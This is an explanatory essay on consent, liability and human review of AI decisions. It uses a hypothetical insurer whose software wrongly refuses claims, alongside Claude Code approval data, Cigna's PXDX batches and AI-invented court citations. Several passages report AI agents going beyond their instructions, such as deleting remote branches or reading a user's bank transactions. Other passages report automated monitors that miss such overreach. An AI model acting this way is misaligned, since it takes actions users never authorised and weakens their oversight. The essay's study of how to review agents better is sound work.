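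According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), unless a business negotiates hard when it buys an agent, it generally bears the loss if the agent wrongly approves a payment to a supplier or sets the wrong price for a product.

Making a business responsible for checking outputs is easier to defend than making a consumer responsible. The insurer can read its refusal letters, test the system and hold anything doubtful, while the company that trained the model has never seen Nadia's policy. The clause does some good if it leads the insurer to give Dr. Marsh enough time.

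The problem starts when each company passes responsibility to the next party. Suppose the insurer's vendor built its system on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contract makes the vendor responsible for checking outputs, and the vendor's contract makes the insurer responsible. The insurer then answers Nadia's complaint by pointing to the clause she accepted at enrolment, even though she is the only one of the four who could not have stopped the letter.

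### When a click makes a contract

In the United States, a click on "I agree" can still serve as a signature. Proskauer explains that the click binds the customer if the company gave proper notice of the terms and the customer showed assent to them.

Two decisions by the same federal appeals court show the difference. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), visitors downloaded free software by clicking a button, and could see a reference to the licence only by scrolling down the page. The court refused to hold them to the licence. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the sign-up screen was uncluttered and had a visible link to the terms beside a statement that creating an account meant accepting them. The court held that this was enough notice, although the customer said he had not read the terms.

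Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed the terms, which is much easier to satisfy than whether Nadia knew of this item. They have good reason to use the easier test, because letting customers escape contracts they hadn't read would encourage them not to read. A court can still strike out a grossly unfair term, and consumer law forbids some others.

Melcher, Culp and Harned warn in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that if an AI agent accepts a website's terms, its user may not be bound by them. They suggest that agents pause and show the terms to a person, or at the very least keep a record and show the terms afterwards, though the person can refuse only if the agent pauses first.

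### Contracts made by electronic agents

American law dealt with automated contracts long before today's AI. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. The act applies when both sides have agreed to do business electronically. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably fit the definition.

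Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". This rule is sensible when a warehouse's computer reorders cardboard boxes, since the supplier needs to know that the order is binding. But it cannot be a control on AI decisions, because it makes the contract valid even if nobody has looked at it.

The official commentary to UETA says the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine", even if nobody reviewed the transaction. This works when the same business programs and uses the machine. With an AI agent, as Proskauer points out, the developer programs it and the customer uses it, and they may want different things. For example, a developer could make its agent prefer a shop that pays for referrals. Under the commentary, a court would probably still hold the customer to the purchase,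 though it might be less willing to enforce the developer's own terms against her.

UETA also leaves ordinary contract law in place, so a buyer can still argue that a seller knew the order was a mistake. The related federal law, E-SIGN, recognises an electronic agent's contract only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

Section 10 comes closer to controlling what happens. It lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. A shop that wants its sales to stand therefore has a reason to show customers a confirmation page.

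The drafters wrote Section 10 for a person's own slip, such as typing 11 instead of 1. Proskauer suggests that it may be relevant when an AI agent misunderstands its user. However, it probably would not release the buyer of 101 two-packs of dog food from the purchase if her own agent placed the order.

### What "specific" consent means in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a higher standard when a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data. As Pistilli and Trevelin explain, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must show it by a clear affirmative act. A company that wants to use the data for several purposes needs consent for each. The person can withdraw consent at any time.

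A company cannot meet this standard with one sentence in the middle of its general terms. If the insurer wanted Nadia's consent both to assess claims and to train its software on medical records, it would have to ask for each separately, and she could accept one and refuse the other. The GDPR therefore does well at letting people refuse one item and keep the rest.

But "specific" refers to the purpose, not to the decision. Deciding claims automatically is one purpose, so a single consent could cover all 10,000 decisions a month. Nadia's consent in January might satisfy the regulation without telling her anything about the letter in July. The right to withdraw has a similar limit, because withdrawing consent in August does not undo a refusal that she has already received. (Companies can also use personal data on other legal grounds, including that they need it to perform a contract, so the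 insurer may not have to ask for consent at all.)

Article 22 of the GDPR may be more useful to her. It restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Her explicit consent can permit such decisions, but the company must then let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. She can contest a decision only after she receives it.

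### How a valid contract can make things worse

Suppose the insurer adds a clause capping what it owes for each wrong refusal at $100. Courts in many places would not enforce the clause, but if one did, the two patients a month who collect would get $200 between them instead of $6,000.

The clause moves $5,800 of loss from the insurer to those two patients. It also removes the insurer's financial reason to check cited exclusions automatically. The check costs $2,000 and used to save the insurer $2,400 a month in compensation, but with the new limit it saves only $80. An insurer that cares only about money therefore cancels it, and the number of wrong refusals rises from 60 back to 100.

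Nadia takes on the risk but gains no power to see the system, choose another one or hold back the letter. The insurer can still do all three, but now has less reason to.

Moving a loss to the user makes sense when the user can avoid it. A woman deciding whether to give an agent her bank card can refuse or set a spending limit, and she may well be more careful if she knows that she will pay for its mistakes. But a limit that the agent can ignore gives her little protection. In one of Proskauer's examples, an agent told to buy running shoes for under $100 spends £250.

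### The case for agreeing once

Lawyers and economists have long known that customers don't read standard terms, and some of them think it matters less than it seems.

The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the classic defence in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He accepted that nobody assents to each line of a printed form. But he argued that customers do agree to the type of deal and the few terms they discussed, such as the price. They also give a *blanket assent* to the seller's other terms, provided these are not unreasonable or indecent and do not destroy the meaning of what the two sides discussed.

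This describes rather well what happened in January. Nadia agreed to pay a premium for cover that included physiotherapy, and she left the paperwork to the insurer. Her blanket assent extends to the use of software to process claims, because that is not unreasonable. It can also extend to the 1,900 correct refusals. But a refusal based on an invented exclusion takes away the cover she paid for, which Llewellyn's proviso forbids. His theory therefore supports the insurer's use of software, but not the 100 harmful decisions.

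Someone still has to tell these apart from the other 1,900. Under Llewellyn's theory, a judge does this, long after the letters have gone out. Llewellyn was explaining which terms a court should enforce, and never claimed that blanket assent would stop a seller from breaking them.

Economists have a different reply, the *informed-minority hypothesis*. It holds that in a competitive market, a minority of customers who read the terms can protect the rest. If a seller can't tell who reads the terms, it has to offer everyone terms that the readers would accept.

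How large the minority must be depends on the money. Let *s* be the share of shoppers who read a harsh term and leave because of it, *m* the profit the seller loses on each of them, and *g* what the term earns from each customer who stays. The seller gains from the harsh term if

(1 − s) × g > s × m.

Bakos and colleagues found that at most about two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence, so *s* can hardly be above 0.2%. If a lost customer costs the seller $500, a harsh term pays for itself once it earns a little over $1 from each customer who stays. This estimate favours the hypothesis because it assumes that everyone who opens the licence finds the term and leaves, whereas Marotta-Wurgler's readers bought the product anyway.

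Consent works better when journalists, consumer groups and services such as ConductAtlas read the terms on everyone's behalf, because they can warn thousands of people at once. Bogdana Rakova, an AI researcher then at the Mozilla Foundation, mentions the backlash against the video-call company Zoom, whose 2023 terms seemed to let it train AI on customers' calls. Zoom soon revised the terms, which shows that a few determined readers can change a contract.

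However, they would find nothing to object to in the insurer's clause. "We may use automated tools to assess claims" is short, honest and probably common. The fault is in the letters, which competition over contract wording does not affect. A watchdog could help much more by comparing how often insurers reverse their refusals.

### The comparison with a power of attorney

The best argument for letting a user agree once is that people already do this for serious matters. A man going abroad can sign a power of attorney that lets his sister sell his house, pay his bills and sign contracts for him. He doesn't know what she will sign, and the documents don't exist yet. If this is sensible, it seems strange to object that an AI agent's user hasn't approved each action.

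The comparison shows that people can be safe without knowing every item in advance. But the man relies on more than his own signature. He chose his sister, and the law gives her reasons to use her control well. She must act in his interests, stay within the powers he gave her and usually keep records, and a court can make her pay if she abuses her position. She can ask him what he wants, and he can revoke the power while he is mentally capable. A person reads each document, can decline to sign it and may have to answer for it.

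AI providers accept much less. The research project Loyal Agents reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, and none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. Loyal Agents also quotes OpenAI's business agreement, in which the company and its customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors". A company may have good reasons not to act as the legal agent of millions of customers, but if it refuses that role, it isn't entitled to the trust that people place in a legal agent.

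Some terms go further than a power of attorney would. If the sister sold the man's car without authority and the buyer had no reason to think she had it, the sale would not normally bind him. JPMorgan Chase's terms, as PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* quotes them, make customers responsible for an AI agent they use even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". This is understandable, since the bank didn't choose the agent and can't see its instructions. But it means that limiting the agent's authority protects customers much less than limiting his sister's authority protects the man.

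Providers could fix part of this problem by promising defined duties, such as care, obedience and confirmation, in their terms, as Loyal Agents proposes. For purchases, a user could also sign a mandate that states what the agent may buy and for how much. Both measures would make agreeing once much safer for people whose agents work for them.

The comparison with a power of attorney fails completely for the insurer. Its system acts for the insurer, which saves money by refusing claims, so if Nadia's click were a power of attorney, she would have given it to the other side.

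### Rewriting the insurer's clause

The insurer could start by replacing its clause with a short notice on the enrolment screen: "Software decides most claims, and it can refuse them. It sometimes makes mistakes." A checkbox below it would let policyholders ask for a person to read any refusal before it goes out, at no extra cost and with no change in cover. Rakova proposes a similar option in a model agreement, which invites users to refuse particular terms but guarantees only that their reasons will be heard. Ticking the insurer's checkbox would have to change who handles the claim.

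If a tenth of policyholders ticked the box and their claims were typical, someone would read 200 refusals a month, about ten of them wrong. At the usual $20 a letter and a 60% chance of catching each error, the review would cost $4,000 and prevent $18,000 of harm. It is worth doing, but it leaves 90 wrong refusals among people who probably never noticed the box. It would be better to have a person read every refusal unless the policyholder opts out.

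The checkbox still can't show Nadia the letter, so the insurer has to contact her again in July, once the letter exists. It could send a proposed refusal that quotes the exclusion and gives its page number in her policy, then wait ten days before the refusal takes effect. If she objected, Dr. Marsh or another decision owner would have to compare the letter with the policy before releasing it. Nadia could object to this one decision without giving up her insurance, and a missing page would be easier to notice than a mistake in a letter that said only "not covered".

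This might help some of the 50 patients a month who assume the exclusion is real. It would not help those who are too ill to check or who never open the letter, so the insurer could not treat silence as agreement.

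## Asking for approval one action at a time

The proposed refusal gives Nadia one decision to consider while she can still object to it. An AI system could likewise show a person each action and wait for a yes or no before taking it. In principle, this *action-level approval* has none of the enrolment clause's faults, because the person sees an action the system has already proposed and can refuse it without refusing the others.

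Programmers have tried approving AI actions one at a time more than anyone else. Their coding agents write software and run commands on their computers, and many ask before doing anything that could cause damage. After a few dozen such questions, many people click "yes" without reading or tell the agent to stop asking, so they end up giving general consent again.

### What Claude Code's users approve

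The largest set of figures concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work ahead. So users are willing to say no to the agent, but they rarely do so at individual prompts.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Most commands are safe, and if one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

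To test attention to approval prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%). An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

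The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Having a person review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making *auto mode*, in which the automated check replaces most prompts, the default setting for many customers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with a year's work on the machine might check commands more carefully. With more than 1,000 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain, because each tester saw only one planted command and the comparison is between different people.

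Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But another model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may have picked different modes for different work.

### From one approval to a standing permission

A person who tires of prompts can usually turn them off. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an *allow-rule* by June 2026, which lets some kind of command run without a prompt. Some of these rules are very broad: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

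Bypass mode removes all approval prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

A click on "don't ask again" is better informed than Nadia's click at enrolment, because the user has seen one example of what is being approved. But it also covers later commands that the agent has not yet written. The risk depends on how broad the rule is. Permission to run a tool that tidies the layout of code can cover hundreds of later actions with little risk.

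*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had given standing permission for actions to run without approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a real decision.

People who stop approving actions one at a time may still be supervising the agent, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were probably watching it work instead of approving each action.

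### What other researchers have found

Independent surveys show that people approve a great deal without reading it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). One possible reason is that heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

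For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true figures could well be worse.

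Experiments outside Anthropic give people much better marks.

| Experiment | People deciding | Share of requests they should have refused | Share of those they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

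In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Another group, who saw the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, approved 24.2%. But this group's median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and they approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

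In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

The three results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the bad requests differed. Some of Yan's were mild. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few would call dangerous. The share of bad requests probably matters a lot too, because a reviewer soon learns to look for trouble when every second request is unsafe. In a visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Bad requests in real coding work are surely closer to the rare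 case.

Yan also tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of out-of-bounds actions. Nearly all of the 148 failures were actions they approved when asked, and only 15 came from an "allow" rule. It is not clear why they approved so many, but perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the matter was under control.

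### Why attention fades

*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Each time a person approves a harmless prompt, they learn that approving is safe. This lesson is hard to unlearn because it is mostly correct, since nearly all prompts are harmless.

*Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, is a field study of more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users continued past 23% of warnings about malicious software but 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear on harmless sites. Firefox users continued past only 33% of certificate warnings, so design matters as well as false alarms. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as permission warnings appeared on their phones. People heeded the warnings substantially less over time,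 but the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

Doctors see similar warnings when they prescribe drugs. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that outpatient clinicians overrode about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged roughly half of those overrides appropriate and the rest inappropriate.

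Repetition seems to make people ignore prompts more than the passage of time does. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders about the same patient were repeated. But the clinicians did not gradually become less responsive to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that having an agent ask fewer near-identical questions will help more than asking people to stay alert.

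### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. The 10 are an assumption, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at the average rate of 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person after 50 prompts, at 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Automated check, at 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

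At 10 seconds each, 10,000 prompts take a person 28 hours to answer. That is 20 hours for each dangerous command stopped at the average rate, and 56 hours at the lower rate. A person who approves 97% of the prompts rejects 300, of which at most one or two are dangerous, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of safety.

People could instead review only the actions that the automated check flags. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would flag about 40 harmless commands along with nine dangerous ones. This is a rough estimate because the rates for harmless and dangerous actions come from different tests. A person would then face about 49 prompts instead of 10,000, few enough to read properly, and nearly one in five would be dangerous.

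### Which actions deserve a prompt

A prompt is worth showing if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of reading it:

p × c × L > r,

where *p* is the chance that the action is dangerous, *c* the chance that the person catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *r* the cost of the person's time. At $120 an hour, 10 seconds cost $0.33. If a dangerous command does $3,000 of harm, a prompt for every command prevents $0.41 on average at the 13.6% rate, but only $0.15 at 5%. Asking about everything barely pays at first and then loses money.

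Now suppose the agent asks only about the 500 riskiest commands, which include eight of the 10 dangerous ones. A reviewer who catches only 17% of those eight still prevents about $8 of harm per prompt, well above the $2 cost of a full minute of reading. The reviewer stops the same 1.4 dangerous commands as before, but in about eight hours instead of 28. With a minute for each command, the reviewer may well catch more, and would catch almost five at the 60% rate assumed for the insurer's readers.

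The riskiest actions are those that can't be undone, that cost a lot, or that affect people and systems outside the user's own work. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions roughly this way. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, since programmers can restore earlier versions. It is designed to block actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, and changing shared systems. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

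In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But when Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, 36% said they often approve access to the internet and outside services without close review, the highest share for any type. This is risky because an agent can't retrieve data it has sent to the wrong place.

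The insurer can apply the same test. If its system pays an ordinary claim by mistake, the insurer loses some money and may recover it. A person should review the 2,000 refusals because a patient who is wrongly refused may go without treatment before anyone corrects the error. About one in 20 refusals is wrong, so the reviewer will find errors often enough to keep checking carefully.

### Plans or steps

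Users reject many plans but few commands, which is one reason to ask only about plans. A plan also comes once, at a natural pause, and tells the user what the agent is trying to do, while a single command often makes no sense alone. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the request looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices.

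An approved plan doesn't contain the commands that the agent writes later. If approving the plan covers everything that follows, the approval works like the enrolment clause on a smaller scale. The user should approve the plan's general direction, then decide separately on each of the few steps that are hard to undo.

Longer tasks also need pauses partway through so the user can check the work. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, but finishes five without an error 77% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a model of how long people take to find and repair errors to decide where an agent should pause. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured convenience more than safety, so the pauses it found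 best may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are reading by occasionally inserting a request they should reject, as Anthropic did, and recording whether they reject it. Airport security has used this method for years. The X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it.

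The insurer could add five letters with invented exclusions to Dr. Marsh's 240 refusals each month. She should know that there are test letters but not which ones they are, and the system must hold them back whatever she decides. At $20 a letter, this costs $100 a month. If she really catches 60% of errors, she will miss all five only about 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% will miss all five almost half the time. Missing all five in one month is therefore a reason to look further, and six months of results give a fair estimate of the share of errors she catches.

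The planted errors should resemble real ones, including the subtle ones. If they are too crude, Dr. Marsh will learn to spot the test. They should appear both early and late in long sessions, because the insurer needs to know when her attention fades. If it does fade, the insurer should give her fewer letters or shorter sessions before reprimanding her.

### Who answers when software does the checking

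Based on the evidence so far, an automated check can control actions better than a tired person. But software can't face consequences, so someone else has to answer for what the check misses.

The user is the easiest person to blame, and Anthropic's consumer terms already hold the user responsible. That is fairly reasonable for someone who chose the automated check knowing its risks, as the blogger Jeroen Vonk did, accepting responsibility for any trouble. But Vonk points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Those users neither saw the action nor decided that a machine should review it.

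Anthropic says that the check doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's shared history.

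When the check misses an action it should have stopped, each party should be responsible for the choices it can still change. The vendor can answer for how often the check fails and for retesting it after every update, since only the vendor can repair it. An administrator who makes auto mode the default for a whole company can answer for that choice and for which actions still need a person's approval. The user can answer for the instruction and for ignoring a warning they saw.

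Suppose the insurer replaces its readers with a check that catches 89 of the 100 wrong refusals. This rate is generous, because a misquoted exclusion is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Readers would have caught 60, so the check spares 29 more patients and prevents another $87,000 of harm a month. The insurer should probably use it. But 11 wrong letters still go out without any person having read them, and they do $33,000 of harm. Responsibility for these letters can fairly fall on the head of claims rather than Dr. Marsh, because the head of claims chose the check and can send some refusals back to readers.

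The head of claims therefore needs to know how often the check fails. Rereading 50 of the released letters won't show this, because only about one in 170 is wrong, so most samples would contain none. The insurer has to test the check with planted wrong letters as well, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

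## Checking that the reviewer sees the final output

Planted errors show whether a reviewer is reading, but only if the reviewer has the text that contains them. In the insurer's original arrangement, Dr. Marsh signs a list of 2,000 refusals. If she spends four hours a month on it, she has 7.2 seconds for each refusal, but comparing one letter with the policy takes about 10 minutes. More time would hardly help, because the list doesn't contain the letters.

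An organisation can make this mistake in good faith because "human review" can mean a person looking at almost anything connected with an AI system.

### What people review instead of the letter

| What the person reviews | Errors this can catch | Errors this must miss |
|---|---|---|
| The claims policy | An unfair or unlawful rule | A letter that departs from the rule |
| The system's average accuracy | A system that is poor overall or getting worse | Which letters are wrong |
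| A sample of letters | Common faults, and roughly how common they are | Most rare faults, and every error outside the sample |
| A confidence score | Cases the system scores as doubtful | Wrong letters with high scores |
| A summary of the letter | An absurd reason for refusing | Anything wrong in the letter that the summary leaves out |
| A draft | Errors already in the draft | Errors that enter afterwards |

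Averages are especially misleading. If the insurer's system makes no mistakes in the claims it pays, it decides 99% of all claims correctly, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that figure. But all 100 errors are refusals, so one refusal in 20 is wrong. A director who relies on the 99% figure to approve the system learns nothing from it about Nadia's letter.

Sampling is better for measuring errors than for stopping them. Suppose a fault affects five of the 2,000 letters, perhaps because one unusual policy exists in two versions. A random sample of 50 letters has only about a 12% chance of including at least one of them. If the reviewers read the sample after the letters have gone out, their findings can help only later patients.

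Summaries are risky when the same system writes both the summary and the letter. The summary might repeat the invented exclusion, which looks normal to anyone who doesn't have the policy open. It might also give a valid reason that the letter never mentions. Confidence scores have a similar weakness, since a system can give a high score to a genuine exclusion from somebody else's policy.

### Cigna's batches

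In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A Cigna system called PXDX compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. It flagged claims that didn't match, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a single month.

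Dr. Marsh's 7.2 seconds is long by that standard, but the doctors' speed matters less than what they were shown. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records at all, so spending longer on each claim number would have told them no more about the patient.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who reviewed his medical record found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

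The system also made small claims worth refusing. An ordinary refusal cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to pay routine claims faster, and that nobody lost care, since the reviews took place after treatment. A former executive who helped create PXDX said it simply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. No public error rate is available to settle the dispute. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that mentioned an 80% reversal rate, but that figure covered requests for approval before treatment, so it can't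 be applied to PXDX.

In a California lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna's promise of a doctor's review has so far caused it more legal trouble than its denials of benefits. The patients alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that the directors were not involved in reviewing claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In 2025 the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits because none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough facts, Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty continue, which Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes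 to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied both that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PXDX is an "algorithm". The case is moving slowly. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action about PXDX was under way in Connecticut. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals ProPublica counted.

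### Citations that nobody opened

Lawyers usually have the final output in front of them, because they sign the documents they file. Many have still filed briefs citing court cases that an AI system invented. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about invented material of this kind. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). These counts don't show how often AI-assisted filings go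 wrong, because courts may now be looking harder for such errors and the database can't include those that nobody noticed.

A brief can look right and still be wrong, because the evidence of the error is in another document. Hicks matches several kinds of error with the checks that catch them. Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists. Only a careful reading of the case shows whether it supports the lawyer's point, and a citator, a tool that tracks later rulings, shows whether another court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and their case will notice if the brief concedes a good argument for no reason.

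The first check, confirming that each cited case exists, is quick but would miss nearly half of the errors in one analysis. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes that analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations.

Having a second AI system check the first does not replace opening the cited case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before answering, still gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. It also mentions a 2026 court rule that requires filings to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is better than a general duty to review AI output because the lawyer knows which documents to open.

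Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on an automated system that penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund part of its fee.

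The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, and it explains how the errors survived, because an official could read the recommendations closely and agree with all of them without looking at a footnote.

An exclusion cited in an insurer's letter needs to be checked against its source, as a footnote does. Dr. Marsh needs the letter and the patient's actual policy, open at the page the letter cites. If she sees only the system's quotation from the policy, she can't tell whether the policy says that, just as a judge can't tell from a quotation alone whether the case exists.

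### When the text changes after the check

A reviewer can read the right document carefully and still approve something other than what goes out. Security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. In the classic example, a program checks that a user may open a file, but before the program opens it, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a secret one. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program opens the secret file.

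The insurer's final output can differ from the approved draft even without an attacker. Dr. Marsh might approve a draft on Monday, only for the system to rewrite it in plainer language on Tuesday and insert a different exclusion. If 10 of the 100 wrong refusals arise this way, nobody can catch them by reading drafts. Readers who catch 60% of the other 90 stop 54 errors a month instead of 60, so monthly harm is $18,000 higher.

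The letter can also become wrong without changing. Suppose Dr. Marsh correctly approves a refusal on Monday because the doctor's note is missing, and the note arrives before the letter goes out. Comparing the approved letter with the one about to be sent would show no difference. The system would have to check whether anything new had reached the patient's file since Monday.

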